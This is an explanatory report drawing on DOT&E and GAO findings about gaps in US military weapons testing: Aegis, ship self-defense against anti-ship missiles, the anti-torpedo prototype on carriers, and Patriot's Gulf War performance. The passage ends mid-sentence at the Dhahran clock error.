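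Golden Dome's first phase is meant partly to deter a limited attack on the homeland by a rogue nation, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. The agency had a similar mission in mind for the Block IIA in 2020. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's current director, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Golden Dome would draw on systems already in service. He also promised "operationally realistic flight testing" and chances to test at least every quarter (Collins, 2026). Frequent tests could fill the gap left by FTM-44 if some of them test the Block IIA against intercontinental targets with countermeasures.

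### A longer range in the mission statement

DOT&E has broadened its description of Aegis's mission. In its fiscal 2024 report, it said the system defends deployed forces and allies from short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In its fiscal 2025 report, it added "a limited number of LRBM threats", meaning long-range ballistic missiles.

The unclassified chapter does not explain the addition or give a range for the new class. It uses "ICBM" for the missiles that the silo-based system is meant to stop, so "long-range" may mean something slightly different. The entry still refers to deployed forces and allies, and does not assign Aegis to defend the homeland.

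The assessment of performance in the same chapter did not change to match. Regional defenses, including Aegis, had still demonstrated a capability only against missiles with ranges under 4,000 km, apart from raids by short-range ones. DOT&E repeated that flight tests and simulations of Aegis had not covered all the expected missile types or attack sizes.

None of the fiscal 2025 tests listed in the chapter explains the new wording. Aegis intercepted a medium-range target from Guam, simulated engaging a hypersonic one, and fired older SM-3s at ballistic targets in a NATO exercise. Two ground tests covered new Aegis functions, but DOT&E did not say that they involved long-range missiles. The Iranian missiles that Aegis ships engaged that year were aimed at Israel, which is well within medium range of Iran.

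FTM-44 is the best public evidence for adding defense against long-range missiles to the Aegis mission, but it doesn't explain the timing. The test took place in fiscal 2021, and DOT&E left this defense out of the mission in its reports for both that year and fiscal 2024. The change may reflect new plans for using the system, or results that DOT&E cannot publish. The office said it would provide more information in a classified assessment due in February 2026, so members of Congress may have seen evidence that the public has not.

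## Ship defenses against anti-ship missiles that no target could imitate

The destroyers that carry SM-3 interceptors must also defend themselves, above all against anti-ship cruise missiles. These fly under power, like small pilotless aircraft, and many approach a few meters above the waves. In 2003 the Navy tested the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, a new interceptor built to stop them. The targets failed so often that DOT&E could not say whether the interceptor was effective. This was the first time DOT&E had reached that conclusion from a Navy system's operational evaluation. The Navy bought the missile anyway and put it on destroyers and aircraft carriers.

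### A defense measured in seconds

A warship defends itself in layers. Standard Missiles (the SM-2 and SM-6) reach farthest and can also protect other ships. The Evolved Sea Sparrow covers shorter ranges. Some ships also carry the small Rolling Airframe Missile, and the last layer is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar. Jammers and decoys are meant to divert the attacking missile. A combat system coordinates these defenses. Cruisers and destroyers use Aegis, while carriers and many amphibious ships use the Ship Self-Defense System.

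The earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A radar 20 meters above the water can first detect a missile flying five meters above the water when it is about 28 km away. The missile covers that distance in about 95 seconds at 290 meters per second, just under the speed of sound, or in about 32 seconds at two and a half times the speed of sound.

Suppose the crew takes 15 seconds to track the missile and fire, and the interceptor averages 900 meters per second. The interceptor meets the subsonic missile nearly 18 km from the ship. If it misses and the crew takes five seconds to find out, a second interceptor meets the missile at about 12 km, which leaves time for more shots. Against the supersonic missile, the first intercept comes at under 8 km and the second at under 2 km, where wreckage may hit the ship.

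Some supersonic missiles weave as they skim the sea, so the interceptor has to keep correcting its aim. Missiles that fly high come into view earlier but dive steeply at the ship. A hybrid missile cruises below the speed of sound, then sheds a stage and accelerates. If it does this 15 km out, the ship has 18 seconds left instead of 52, and the intercept point its computers had calculated is wrong.

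Several missiles at once are harder still, especially in a "stream raid", where they arrive one behind another from the same direction. The Evolved Sea Sparrow, in its final approach, homes on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so the ship has to illuminate several targets at the same time. Debris from the first intercept clutters the radar picture while the crew decides which missiles are still coming.

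### Why the Navy needs a ship with nobody aboard

In February 1983, during a test of the frigate USS Antrim's defenses, a subsonic target drone struck the ship and killed a civilian instructor. The Navy then restricted close-in tests on crewed ships. That year it began using an unmanned, remotely controlled ship, the former USS Stoddard, as a Self Defense Test Ship. In November 2013, a drone of the same type hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville and injured two sailors during a test the Navy had considered low-risk.

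The Navy will not fly a supersonic target straight at a crewed ship. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2013 reported that the GQM-163, the Navy's supersonic target, had to pass at least 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) to one side. The Navy was working on a better way to destroy a stray target in flight, which might have cut the distance to one nautical mile. DOT&E replied that an earlier target had a one-mile limit from 1998 to 2005, and Aegis ships could not run self-defense tests then either. A missile that is going to miss also poses a different problem for the defense, because it crosses in front of the ship instead of heading for it.

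The current test ship, the former USS Paul F. Foster, is a retired destroyer. Technicians can fit it with the combat systems of various ship classes, and targets can fly close to it. In its fiscal 2013 chapter, DOT&E wrote that a decade of using test ships had repeatedly revealed self-defense shortfalls that the Navy could not otherwise have found and fixed.

### From a few firings to the odds against a raid

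The Navy measures a ship's self-defense by its "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that it defeats every missile in a raid. This probability falls quickly as raids grow. If a ship has a 90 percent chance against each of four missiles, and the engagements are independent, it has a 66 percent chance of stopping all four. To reach 90 percent against the whole raid, it needs more than 97 percent against each missile. Demonstrating that per-missile rate with 95 percent confidence, by live firing alone, would take 114 firings at single missiles without a failure. Those firings still would not test how one missile in a raid can interfere with the interception of another.

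Nobody is going to pay for 114 firings for every class of missile. The Navy's answer has three phases, which DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* (fiscal 2022) sets out:

1. The test ship, carrying the combat system of the class in question, fires at targets that stand in for anti-ship missiles.
2. A crewed ship, usually the first of its class, does the same within the safety limits.
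3. Analysts run a simulation of the combat system against models of enemy missiles, after comparing it with the live results, and calculate the probability.

Live tests are expensive and dangerous, and the Navy gave these as its reasons for relying on simulation. DOT&E approved of the method and in 2013 called the strategy for carriers, amphibious ships and other ships without Aegis "robust". Most of that simulation ran the combat systems' actual software and let the radars, computers and weapons affect one another as they would at sea.

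The corresponding tools for Aegis were weaker. They modeled Aegis from its specifications, so they showed how the system was supposed to work. They treated each step of an engagement separately and did not properly account for how different raids might affect the interceptors. Firings from the test ship with other combat systems had shown that interactions between the steps could greatly change a ship's performance.

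The method therefore depends on realistic targets and a ship to fire from. The Navy has had trouble with both for more than 20 years.

### Fourteen attempts and six results

Thirteen governments jointly developed the Evolved Sea Sparrow, an interceptor designed mainly to counter low-flying supersonic missiles. Early in its last round of tests, in fiscal 2002 and 2003, the test ship fired 15 of the interceptors at various targets, and engineers fixed the faults they found. But the test ship's combat system could not handle some realistic threats, so the Navy changed two of the planned scenarios and moved them to the final evaluation, aboard the new destroyer USS Shoup.

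That made the two most demanding shots harder to arrange, because the Navy now had to fly the targets, weaving supersonic sea-skimmers for one and supersonic high divers for the other, near a crewed ship. In April 2003, off Point Mugu in California, the testers attempted 14 scenarios and got usable results from six. Problems with the targets spoiled the other eight, according to *Evolved Seasparrow Missile (ESSM)*, DOT&E's fiscal 2003 chapter on the missile.

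The evaluation showed that the interceptor could stop subsonic missiles flying low and straight, but not that it could stop missiles that dive from high altitude or the weaving supersonic missiles it was meant for. The interceptor had hit both kinds of target in earlier tests, but DOT&E discounted those results because the tests against the weaving target followed an unrealistic script and the high-diving target did not resemble the real threat closely enough.

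The Navy's test agency read the same evaluation and called the missile effective, with the caveat that nobody had demonstrated its performance against sharply maneuvering supersonic sea-skimming missiles. DOT&E called its effectiveness undetermined. The two offices largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a weapon can be called "effective" when nobody has demonstrated its performance against the main threat it was designed for.

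In January 2004, the month DOT&E reported to Congress, the Navy's acquisition chief approved full production. The approval memo acknowledged that the Navy still had to test the missile against a maneuvering supersonic sea-skimmer, but production did not depend on that test. The fiscal 2004 chapter, also titled *Evolved Seasparrow Missile (ESSM)*, noted that the next scheduled tests included the sea-skimmer but no high diver.

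Four years later the list of open questions had grown. In February 2008 bad weather, a shortage of ships and test equipment, and trouble with other parts of the combat system kept the Navy from finishing a test of the missile from the carrier USS Ronald Reagan. DOT&E's *Evolved SeaSparrow Missile (ESSM)* (fiscal 2008) reported that the missile's effectiveness against several classes of threat was still undetermined. It also found early signs of serious problems in connecting the missile to the carriers' combat system, which differs so much from Aegis that results on one do not establish how the missile would perform with the other.

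The table compares those findings with the state of the Navy's targets in DOT&E's latest annual report.

| Attacking missile | Evolved Sea Sparrow, 2003 | Evolved Sea Sparrow, 2008 | Navy targets, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subsonic missile, low and straight | Demonstrated | Not among the open questions | Available, but needs better jammers |
| Several subsonic missiles at once | No result reported | Undetermined | Same |
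| Supersonic sea-skimmer that maneuvers | Not demonstrated | Undetermined, alone or in a stream | The GQM-163 cannot fly the evasive maneuvers |
| Supersonic high diver | Not demonstrated | Undetermined | The GQM-163 cannot fly the steepest dives |
| Hybrid that accelerates near the end | No test | No credible target | None |

### Targets that came late or not at all

Money was only one of several causes of the shortage. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2008 describes repeated delays in certifying the device that destroys a stray GQM-163 in flight. Because of these delays, the Navy did not conduct critical tests of the combat system on its new San Antonio-class amphibious ships during the scheduled period. The same problem delayed the high-diving version of the target.

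Even the subsonic targets didn't turn like real anti-ship missiles. The missiles skid into a turn and stay level, while the Navy's winged drones bank like airplanes. Banking changes the radar reflection that reaches the ship, and the drone has to fly higher to keep its wingtip out of the water. The Navy was planning a new subsonic drone at the time, and DOT&E expected it to bank too.

The biggest gap was the lack of a target that could imitate the hybrid missile, which DOT&E called "Threat D". In August 2008 the Navy awarded a contract to develop one, the Multi-Stage Supersonic Target, and expected it to be ready in fiscal 2014. Even on that schedule, it would come too late for tests of the SM-6, of a new version of the Rolling Airframe Missile and of a new class of assault ship, all due in fiscal 2010 and 2011.

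DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2017 gives the program's original cost as $297 million. After technical trouble and a restructuring, the estimate rose to $962 million, with the target expected in 2020. In 2014 the Navy's acquisition chief ordered a search for alternatives, and later ended the program, citing the cost, the delay and new intelligence reports.

That decision is hard to judge from outside. At $962 million, the target would have cost more than three times the original plan, and the intelligence may have made the threat look less urgent or less like the target. But the Navy estimated that its alternative, which is classified, would cost $739 million. DOT&E thought the alternative would break the engagement into separate tests so artificial that nobody could interpret the results, and advised the Navy not to pursue it. In its *T&E Resources* for fiscal 2018, DOT&E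 still considered a multi-stage target necessary, both for complete tests of ships' defenses and for checking the simulations.

Some improvements would have cost little by comparison. A 2006 Navy report had found that the GQM-163 could basically represent two enemy missiles, but the Navy had worked mostly on one of them. In 2013 DOT&E estimated that an engineering study of the second would cost $3 million, and altering 12 targets another $1.8 million.

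The shortage also affects tests of jammers and decoys, for which the Navy has hung missile seekers under Learjets. The jets fly higher and slower than a real missile, and the seeker cannot steer the jet off course when a jammer misleads it. Testers can therefore struggle to tell whether the jamming worked. They cannot see where a jammed missile would go next, or whether the ship's interceptors could still hit it.

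### The argument over an Aegis test ship

The Navy fitted its test ship with the combat systems of carriers, amphibious ships and several smaller classes, but not with Aegis, which its cruisers and most of its destroyers use. The gap became urgent with the Flight III destroyer, which combines a new version of Aegis, a new radar and a second version of the Evolved Sea Sparrow missile.

In 2013 DOT&E estimated that an Aegis test ship would cost about $284 million. The Navy could recover $228 million by later moving the equipment to a new destroyer, for a net cost of $56 million. The Navy said it would not buy a test ship. DOT&E rejected the test plan for the new radar because it did not include funding for a test ship, and warned that it would reject the destroyer's plan for the same reason.

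The Navy answered with a study arguing that it could assess the destroyer's self-defense adequately without such a ship. In September 2014 DOT&E found the study's reasoning flawed. Its review was classified, and the public summary does not explain the Navy's reasoning in detail. The Navy could argue that an Aegis destroyer's long-range interceptors should stop most missiles well before the last few kilometers, and that it already had a simulation. But low-flying missiles shorten the range of every layer of the defense, and the Navy lacked the close-in data needed to check the simulation.

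The Deputy Secretary of Defense then stepped in four times, as DOT&E recounts in the fiscal 2017 chapter:

- In December 2014 the Deputy Secretary ordered the Pentagon's cost-assessment office to find a workable option. That office examined four, all of which needed money from fiscal 2018.
- In February 2016 the Deputy Secretary told the Navy to start buying the parts that take longest to make, and to submit a joint test strategy by July 29. The Navy budgeted for some of the parts, then removed the money. It did not submit the strategy.
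- In November 2016 the Deputy Secretary told the Navy to fund the ship and its targets in full. The Navy did so, then took out all the money.
- In May 2017 the Deputy Secretary told the Navy to put it back.

The fiscal 2018 chapter doesn't report whether the Navy obeyed. It calls for a test ship with "capabilities to support testing" in the final seconds of an attack, but no longer specifies one equipped with Aegis. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2024, the Navy had still not decided which test ship to use for future Aegis improvements.

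This attempt at a release gate was stronger than most in the Pentagon's records. The test office had rejected a plan in writing, and the department's second most senior official had backed the office with direct orders. But the orders did not stop the Navy from building the destroyers. The Navy took delivery of the first Flight III ship, USS Jack H. Lucas, in June 2023 and began operational testing of the ship's combat system the following fiscal year.

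### What had gone to sea by 2026

The Navy had even less evidence about the defenses of its littoral combat ships, which are small warships for coastal waters. DOT&E reported that, as of fiscal 2022, both versions had deployed without any operational test of their defenses against anti-ship cruise missiles, although the Navy's test strategy had covered them since 2008.

The carrier USS Gerald R. Ford first deployed in May 2023, earlier than its test plan had assumed. By then, its crew had practiced against drones and fast boats. The Navy planned a series of live firings against various imitation cruise missiles for early 2025, but unplanned maintenance prevented them. It had not set a new date when DOT&E reported in March 2026. Analysts also need those firings to check the simulation of the ship's defenses. Most of the fixes for combat-system faults that DOT&E had identified in April 2022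 still had no funding.

No other ship has the Ford's main radar, and the Navy intends to replace it. The next carrier in the class will have a different radar and a newer version of the combat system. If the firings are delayed much further, their results may apply to a configuration the Ford no longer has.

The Zumwalt class of stealthy destroyers has come furthest. In May 2025 the Navy finished the simulation runs meant to predict the class's chance of defeating cruise missiles and aircraft. The program office had recommended accepting the simulation for this purpose five months earlier, but DOT&E was still working with the Navy's testers to determine what they could properly use the simulation for. The public report gives no result.

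The Navy expects to finish operational testing of the newest version of Aegis, installed on USS Jack H. Lucas, and accredit its simulation in fiscal 2028, four or five years after it received the ship. Tests of older versions also continue. A March 2025 trial aboard the cruiser USS Chosin exposed tracking problems, and mechanical trouble on the ship cut it short. DOT&E judged one recent Aegis upgrade unsuitable for service because it was too unreliable and too often unavailable. Its assessment of that upgrade's combat performance is classified.

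The Navy is trying to make the GQM-163 more agile and to give both its supersonic and subsonic targets better jammers. DOT&E also lists the need for a target that goes from subsonic to supersonic flight. The first contract for one came 18 years before that list, and DOT&E mentions no program to build it. The old test ship is wearing out. The Navy expects to retire it in fiscal 2029 and has not settled on a replacement.

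### The Red Sea

In October 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen began launching missiles and drones, first toward Israel and soon afterwards at shipping and US warships in the Red Sea. Shooting them down was the longest test of the Navy's air defenses in decades. By January 2025, when the Navy published a count of the weapons it had used, no missile had hit a US warship. The crews had stayed alert for months against unscripted attacks that came straight at them, which range safety rules forbid in tests. On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to destroy a cruise missile about a mile away.

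The fighting involved three main kinds of weapon. Drones were the most numerous and the slowest. The anti-ship cruise missiles were largely subsonic and of Iranian design or origin, so they belonged to the class that the Evolved Sea Sparrow had beaten in 2003. The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles at ships, which nobody had done in war before. These come down faster than sound, so stopping them did extend the record. But a ballistic missile follows an arc that radar can detect from far off and a computer can largely predict, so it is only a partial substitute for a missile that dives from high altitude under power.

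The raids were also easier than the ones DOT&E worries about. In one of the largest, on January 9, 2024, four US and British warships and fighters from a carrier shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. That raid was demanding, but defeating it is little evidence of how one ship would fare against a stream of four supersonic missiles that reach it half a minute after crossing the horizon.

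Most of the interceptors came from the outer layer. The Navy counted roughly 120 SM-2s and 80 SM-6s, but only about 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s combined. The outer layer's success supports the Navy's view that long-range interceptors will usually stop threats like these. It also means that the short-range missile at the center of the 2003 dispute got little use.

During combat operations in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 by mistake. The aircrew ejected and survived. A count of intercepted missiles would not include this kind of failure.

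No publicly confirmed engagement in the campaign involved a supersonic sea-skimmer or a hybrid missile that accelerates near the end of its flight. Analysts could still use the ships' recordings for testing by replaying the attacks in the Aegis simulation and checking whether it predicts what happened. DOT&E's public chapter on Aegis for fiscal 2025 mentions no such comparison. The comparison would be most useful for drones, subsonic missiles and ballistic missiles. The Navy would still have no test target that imitates the hybrid missile, and no battle involving one to check its model against.

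## The anti-torpedo weapon put on aircraft carriers before it was tested

In February 2014 the aircraft carrier USS George H. W. Bush left for the Middle East with a prototype weapon for destroying enemy torpedoes. In every test before the ship sailed, the practice torpedoes had run deeper than most real ones would. The Navy later installed the system, part of a program called Surface Ship Torpedo Defense, on four more carriers. In September 2018 the Navy stopped development and planned to remove the equipment from all five.

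### From a noise in the water to a launch

The system has two main parts, a warning system and a small interceptor torpedo. DOT&E describes how they work together:

1. The carrier tows a cable of underwater microphones, which pick up the sound of an approaching torpedo. The Navy also wanted the array to send out pings and listen for echoes (active sonar), but never got this part working reliably enough to deploy.
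2. Computers combine the sounds with tracks from the ship's radar and raise an alert on consoles on the bridge and in the combat direction center.
3. An operator decides whether to fire, and the console works out where to send the interceptor.
4. A tube on deck launches the interceptor, which is about 17 cm across and just over two meters long. It homes in on the attacking torpedo and destroys it by ramming it or with a small warhead.

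In most tests at sea, the crew fired a reusable interceptor with an electric motor, because the real weapon's chemical engine was expensive and hard to reuse. The two versions were otherwise identical, but the engine determines how fast and how far the interceptor can go.

### Why the Navy hurried

Ships usually defend themselves with noisemakers that lure away torpedoes homing on sound. A wake-homing torpedo instead follows the churned water behind a ship, weaving across the wake until it reaches the hull. The naval analyst Norman Friedman said that almost any country the United States might fight has these torpedoes, and that the usual countermeasures don't work against them (USNI News' *Navy Develops Torpedo Killing Torpedo* (2013)).

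The Navy had worked on an anti-torpedo weapon for more than ten years, originally for destroyers. It sped up the work after the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in March 2010 and after the US Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East, filed an urgent request. It also decided to protect carriers and supply ships first.

In its February 2012 budget document, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense* (2012), the U.S. Navy planned six prototypes for carriers, plus a "hybrid" that would give one carrier "some capability" sooner. It cited the lack of torpedo defense on its most valuable ships, recent events and changing threats. The prototypes would fill the gap until the finished system arrived in fiscal 2018, because manufacturing would not be ready at an acceptable risk before then.

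### Six years of test reports

The table lists the main tests of the warning system and interceptor together from a ship.

| Test | Ship and place | What the testers completed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | USS George H. W. Bush, off Virginia | Seven events, all with electric interceptors |
| November 2013 | USS George H. W. Bush, off Virginia | Five interceptors fired, two of them with the real engine |
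| November 2014 | USS Theodore Roosevelt, off Virginia | Three of nine planned events, with electric interceptors only |
| July 2016 | Cargo ship USNS Brittin, Nanoose Bay, Canada | Eleven interceptor launches, including salvos |
| October 2017 | Cargo ship USNS Benavidez, Nanoose Bay | Three official events and five contractor detection events, not carried out as planned |

The Navy announced that the carrier had engaged seven "torpedo-like targets" with seven interceptors in the May 2013 test, in a release carried by Army Recognition. The test looked like a success, but seven is the number of targets engaged, which may differ from the number hit.

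For the November test, a quick assessment to support early deployment, the Navy added civilian sonar specialists to watch the displays, and detection improved. In its fiscal 2013 report, DOT&E found that the warning system had some ability to detect certain types of torpedo and that a properly aimed interceptor could home in on some of the surrogates. But the test took place off Virginia, where sound conditions were easier than in the area where the carrier was going and fewer things could cause a false alarm. For safety, the testers also followed a tight script that let the operators concentrate on detecting torpedoes and firing. DOT&E therefore could not judge how often the system would raise false alarms or how much they would disrupt the carrier's mission.

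The Navy also ran the surrogates and interceptors deep so that they would not hit the carrier, but most torpedoes aimed at ships run closer to the surface, where echoes from waves and bubbles can confuse sonar. Earlier tests of the interceptor had not covered this region either, because they focused on predicting how it would perform in the scenarios planned for November.

The fiscal 2014 report covered the Bush's deployment, which lasted from February to November 2014. In March, the Navy found a fault in the device that arms the interceptor's warhead. According to DOT&E, the fault would have significantly reduced the weapon's effectiveness. Engineers developed a fix but could not install it in the weapons aboard because of safety concerns and the ship's schedule, so the carrier spent most of its deployment with interceptors that the Navy knew were faulty. DOT&E sent its classified early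 fielding report in April, after the ship had left, and had to update it in August.

That November, bad weather and other problems cut short the tests on USS Theodore Roosevelt. The testers completed only two of four official events and one of five contractor events, and the crew fired interceptors in only some of those events. The new active sonar also failed, so the carrier deployed in March 2015 with an array that could only listen. DOT&E now warned that the easy waters might have made the test results look too good.

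By the fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E had concluded that the system "has not demonstrated an effective capability" against realistic torpedo attacks. It attributed most of the system's ability to detect torpedoes and raise alerts to the contractors watching the displays. Contractors also sailed with the carriers, so the tests matched the deployments in that respect. But the finding meant that the automatic alerts were weak, and that the results might not hold once sailors took over from the contractors. DOT&E had already recommended a new test for that change.

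In August and September 2015, engineers at Nanoose Bay tested the interceptors in shallower engagements against several torpedoes at once. The interceptors hit some and missed others, even in the easier parts of the test area. The engineers used experimental software that the Navy did not intend to put on the carriers, so even the hits were only indirect evidence of how well the weapons at sea worked.

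The next year's test was the most encouraging. A salvo of interceptors stopped a salvo of surrogate torpedoes, and the equipment had no hardware failures, including during 64 hours of active sonar use. But a highly qualified operator was watching for the torpedoes, the surrogates did not follow realistic paths, and the testers included nothing likely to set off a false alarm. DOT&E also suspected, in its fiscal 2016 report, that the surrogates were louder than most real torpedoes in some circumstances.

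In October 2017 the Navy's operational testers tried again. Problems with the surrogates, the test equipment and the interceptors kept them from following the approved plan. They completed two events with two torpedoes at once and one with a single torpedo. Qualified sailors and contractors raised alerts, and the active sonar detected moderately quiet and slow torpedoes. DOT&E reported these results in its fiscal 2017 chapter but still could not say whether the system could defend a ship against a salvo.

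The warning system raised no false alerts in 45 hours in October 2017, but the waters were largely clear of other ships. The sample was also small. Even if conditions had been realistic, the true rate could have been as high as one false alert every 15 hours (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a crew that fired one interceptor at every alert would use up a carrier's eight in five days.

The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers* (2019) said DOT&E had found that false alarms were frequent when many ships were nearby. DOT&E's public reports are more cautious. They say the deployments helped identify sources of false alerts, but they do not give a rate.

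The last report, DOT&E's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System* for fiscal 2018, found too little data to assess the system's effectiveness or suitability. The interceptor had shown "some capability" to defeat a torpedo, but its reliability was uncertain and its lethality had not been tested.

### Meeting a specification without facing a real torpedo

The active sonar met the technical specifications in the Navy's requirements document by fiscal 2017, according to DOT&E. The War Zone reported more broadly that the testing had met the Navy's requirements. Neither result showed how well the system would work against an enemy torpedo.

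The surrogates were older US torpedoes and training targets, built to run deeper than many torpedoes that attack ships. The Navy had not accredited them as representing any real threat, and it had not measured how much noise they made at realistic depths, so they could have been louder or quieter than the weapons they stood in for.

This matters because the array detects torpedoes by their noise. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the array can detect a torpedo with four times the sound power from twice as far away. Suppose a torpedo gains on a carrier at 10 meters a second. If the array first detects it 3 km away, the crew has five minutes to respond. The array would detect a surrogate with four times the sound power at 6 km, giving the crew ten minutes. A crew could therefore get the required warning time in the test but not in combat. A quieter surrogate would have the opposite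 effect, and without measurements nobody could correct for either.

The interceptor also has to get close enough to the torpedo and detonate at the right moment. Navy tests of an earlier version's warhead in 2002 and 2008 suggested that the interceptor would destroy some types of torpedo if it did both. In August 2015 engineers tested the warhead and its repaired arming device on land, and the results appeared good. But the Navy still didn't have enough data on whether the interceptor could get close to a torpedo running near the surface.

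The Navy could have avoided some of these limits. DOT&E repeatedly suggested using a ship with a shallower hull, which would have let the Navy safely test the warning system against torpedoes nearer the surface. DOT&E acknowledged that testing complete interceptions there would risk collisions between the interceptors and their targets. Those collisions could have been expensive, but the weapon might have to work by colliding with torpedoes.

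### Five carriers and a slow withdrawal

In the summer of 2016, the Navy cut the program's future funding, which halted development and government testing after fiscal 2017. The Navy removed $65.6 million from the fiscal 2018 budget but kept money for the five systems already delivered (U.S. Navy, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, 2017). In February 2018, it was still preparing interceptors for two carrier deployments that year (U.S. Navy, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, 2018).

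The Navy suspended the effort that September. Its acquisition chief, James Geurts, said in February 2019 that officials had weighed the system's effectiveness against its cost and decided to "pull that off the ships," Defense Daily reported. He thought the Navy could protect its carriers with other technologies.

The U.S. Navy's budget document *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense* (March 2019) put research and development spending at about $750 million through fiscal 2017 and projected a total of $812 million. Both figures cover the wider program, including work on a towed decoy called Nixie. The Navy requested $15.8 million for fiscal 2020 to start removing the anti-torpedo system, reinstall Nixies and keep the remaining systems ready.

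The same document lists software for firing interceptors in salvos as "currently in fleet use". The Navy had expanded the system's use on its carriers from single torpedoes to salvos, although DOT&E had found after the last test that nobody knew whether the system could stop a salvo.

The Navy planned to remove the system from each carrier as it went into the shipyard, and to finish by the end of fiscal 2023. Until then, crews had to stay qualified on it. In July and August 2019, sailors aboard USS Dwight D. Eisenhower loaded and launched training interceptors during an inspection, according to The War Zone's *Sailors On U.S. Navy Carriers Are Still Training To Use Unreliable Anti-Torpedo* (2019). A Navy spokesman said they needed the practice for future deployments.

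The removal then fell behind schedule. *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, a summary of the Navy's fiscal 2024 request by the budget-tracking site HigherGov, lists its completion for fiscal 2025 to 2027. HigherGov's summary of the fiscal 2026 request shows that support for the interceptor had ended in fiscal 2024, but the Navy still planned to support the warning system on two carriers.

### Was a prototype better than nothing?

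The argument for installing the weapon to protect the carriers was reasonable at first. They had no other weapon that could destroy an incoming torpedo, and the prototype had some success against single surrogate torpedoes in easy water conditions. A captain under attack would probably have wanted it.

But the system could not warn a ship unless its array was in the water, and the crews of the Roosevelt and USS Harry S. Truman rarely put it out during their deployments. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that carrier operations kept crews from using it for most of their time at sea. The carriers also appear to have given up their Nixies to make room for the prototype, since the Navy later paid to put them back. If so, the prototype replaced a decoy that might have worked against some torpedoes, though probably not against most wake-homing ones.

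The Navy also hoped to learn from having the system at sea. In 2013 Brad Robinson, who worked with the fleet on the program, told Naval Technology that the team was "collecting noise and acoustics that we were unable to previously". The deployments of the Bush and the Roosevelt helped identify sources of false alarms, but crews seldom used the array, so contractors collected much less data than they had expected. The July 2016 test on a cargo ship, which used parts taken off returning carriers, produced a large amount of data.

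Sending prototypes to sea also delayed the finished system. The same small group of Navy staff and contractors had to build and install the equipment, support the crews and continue development, often without a complete warning system of their own to test. DOT&E blamed this for a delay of three to four years, as the planned start of service moved from 2018 to 2022. The active sonar had failed as early as 2011, so the program might have been late anyway, but early fielding left fewer people and less equipment to fix the sonar.

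Geurts argued that taking the system off the ships did not make the work a waste. The Navy has since used the interceptor's equipment in a newer small torpedo, the Compact Rapid Attack Weapon, and is adding the warning technology to Nixie. *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Anti-Torpedo Weapon Rollout in Coming Years*, from Naval News, reports plans to install the combined system on more than 165 ships, starting with carriers, with development continuing through fiscal 2030. Naval News calls the new weapon "proven" because attack submarines already carry it. But the Navy was developing the weapon's first software version for use against submarines, and expected to work on the version for stopping torpedoes until late fiscal 2026.

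## Patriot and THAAD, extended to new missiles in tests and in war

The US Army built Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, then adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It first faced such missiles in war in January 1991, when Iraq began firing modified versions of the Soviet Scud at Israel and Saudi Arabia. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that made Patriot, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). Ten days later, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

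### From aircraft to Scuds

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and, typically, eight launchers with four missiles each. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO official's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the Army adapted the system in two steps. The first, finished in 1988, changed the software so that the radar could detect and track certain Soviet missiles. A battery could then defend itself, but its interceptors could not destroy a warhead. The second, PAC-2, added a faster fuse and a warhead with larger fragments.

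The PAC-2 interceptor explodes near its target instead of ramming it, and must be within five to ten meters to do lethal damage. It meets a Scud almost head-on, at up to about 3.5 km/s, so they can close the last ten meters in about three thousandths of a second. A fuse designed for aircraft would detonate the interceptor too late, and the explosion would hit the empty rear of the missile instead of the warhead at the front.

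According to the Army, PAC-2 succeeded in all its engineering tests against missile targets. But Iraqi engineers had modified the Scud, cutting its warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg and lengthening its fuel tanks, which doubled its range to about 600 km. The new version, the Al-Hussein, flew at 2.0 to 2.2 km/s, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 km/s for the Soviet missile that Patriot was designed to stop. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein.

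The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, changed the software in less than a week. The Army had only three PAC-2 missiles at the time, but emergency production put about 600 in the region by the end of January. The alternative was no defense, but this speed left little time to find out what else was different about the new threat.

One difference was that the Al-Hussein usually broke apart as it reentered the atmosphere. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by physicists whom the American Physical Society asked to examine the dispute, suggests several causes, including the missile's higher speed and a center of gravity farther back. The warhead came down on a complicated path, followed by a stream of debris. The breakup acted like a countermeasure, whether or not Iraq intended it, and Israeli officers tried to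 stop Patriots from wasting interceptors on the wreckage.

### The clock at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure at Dhahran to a different cause, the way the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted that count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost a little time. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 95 billionths of a second for every tenth counted, or about one second in 12 days.

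Once the radar had spotted a possible Scud, it looked for the missile again only inside a small predicted area called the range gate. A clock error of *t* seconds moved that area by *v* × *t*, where *v* is the missile's speed. GAO calculated the shift after various periods of continuous running, and its figures correspond to a speed of about 2,000 meters per second:

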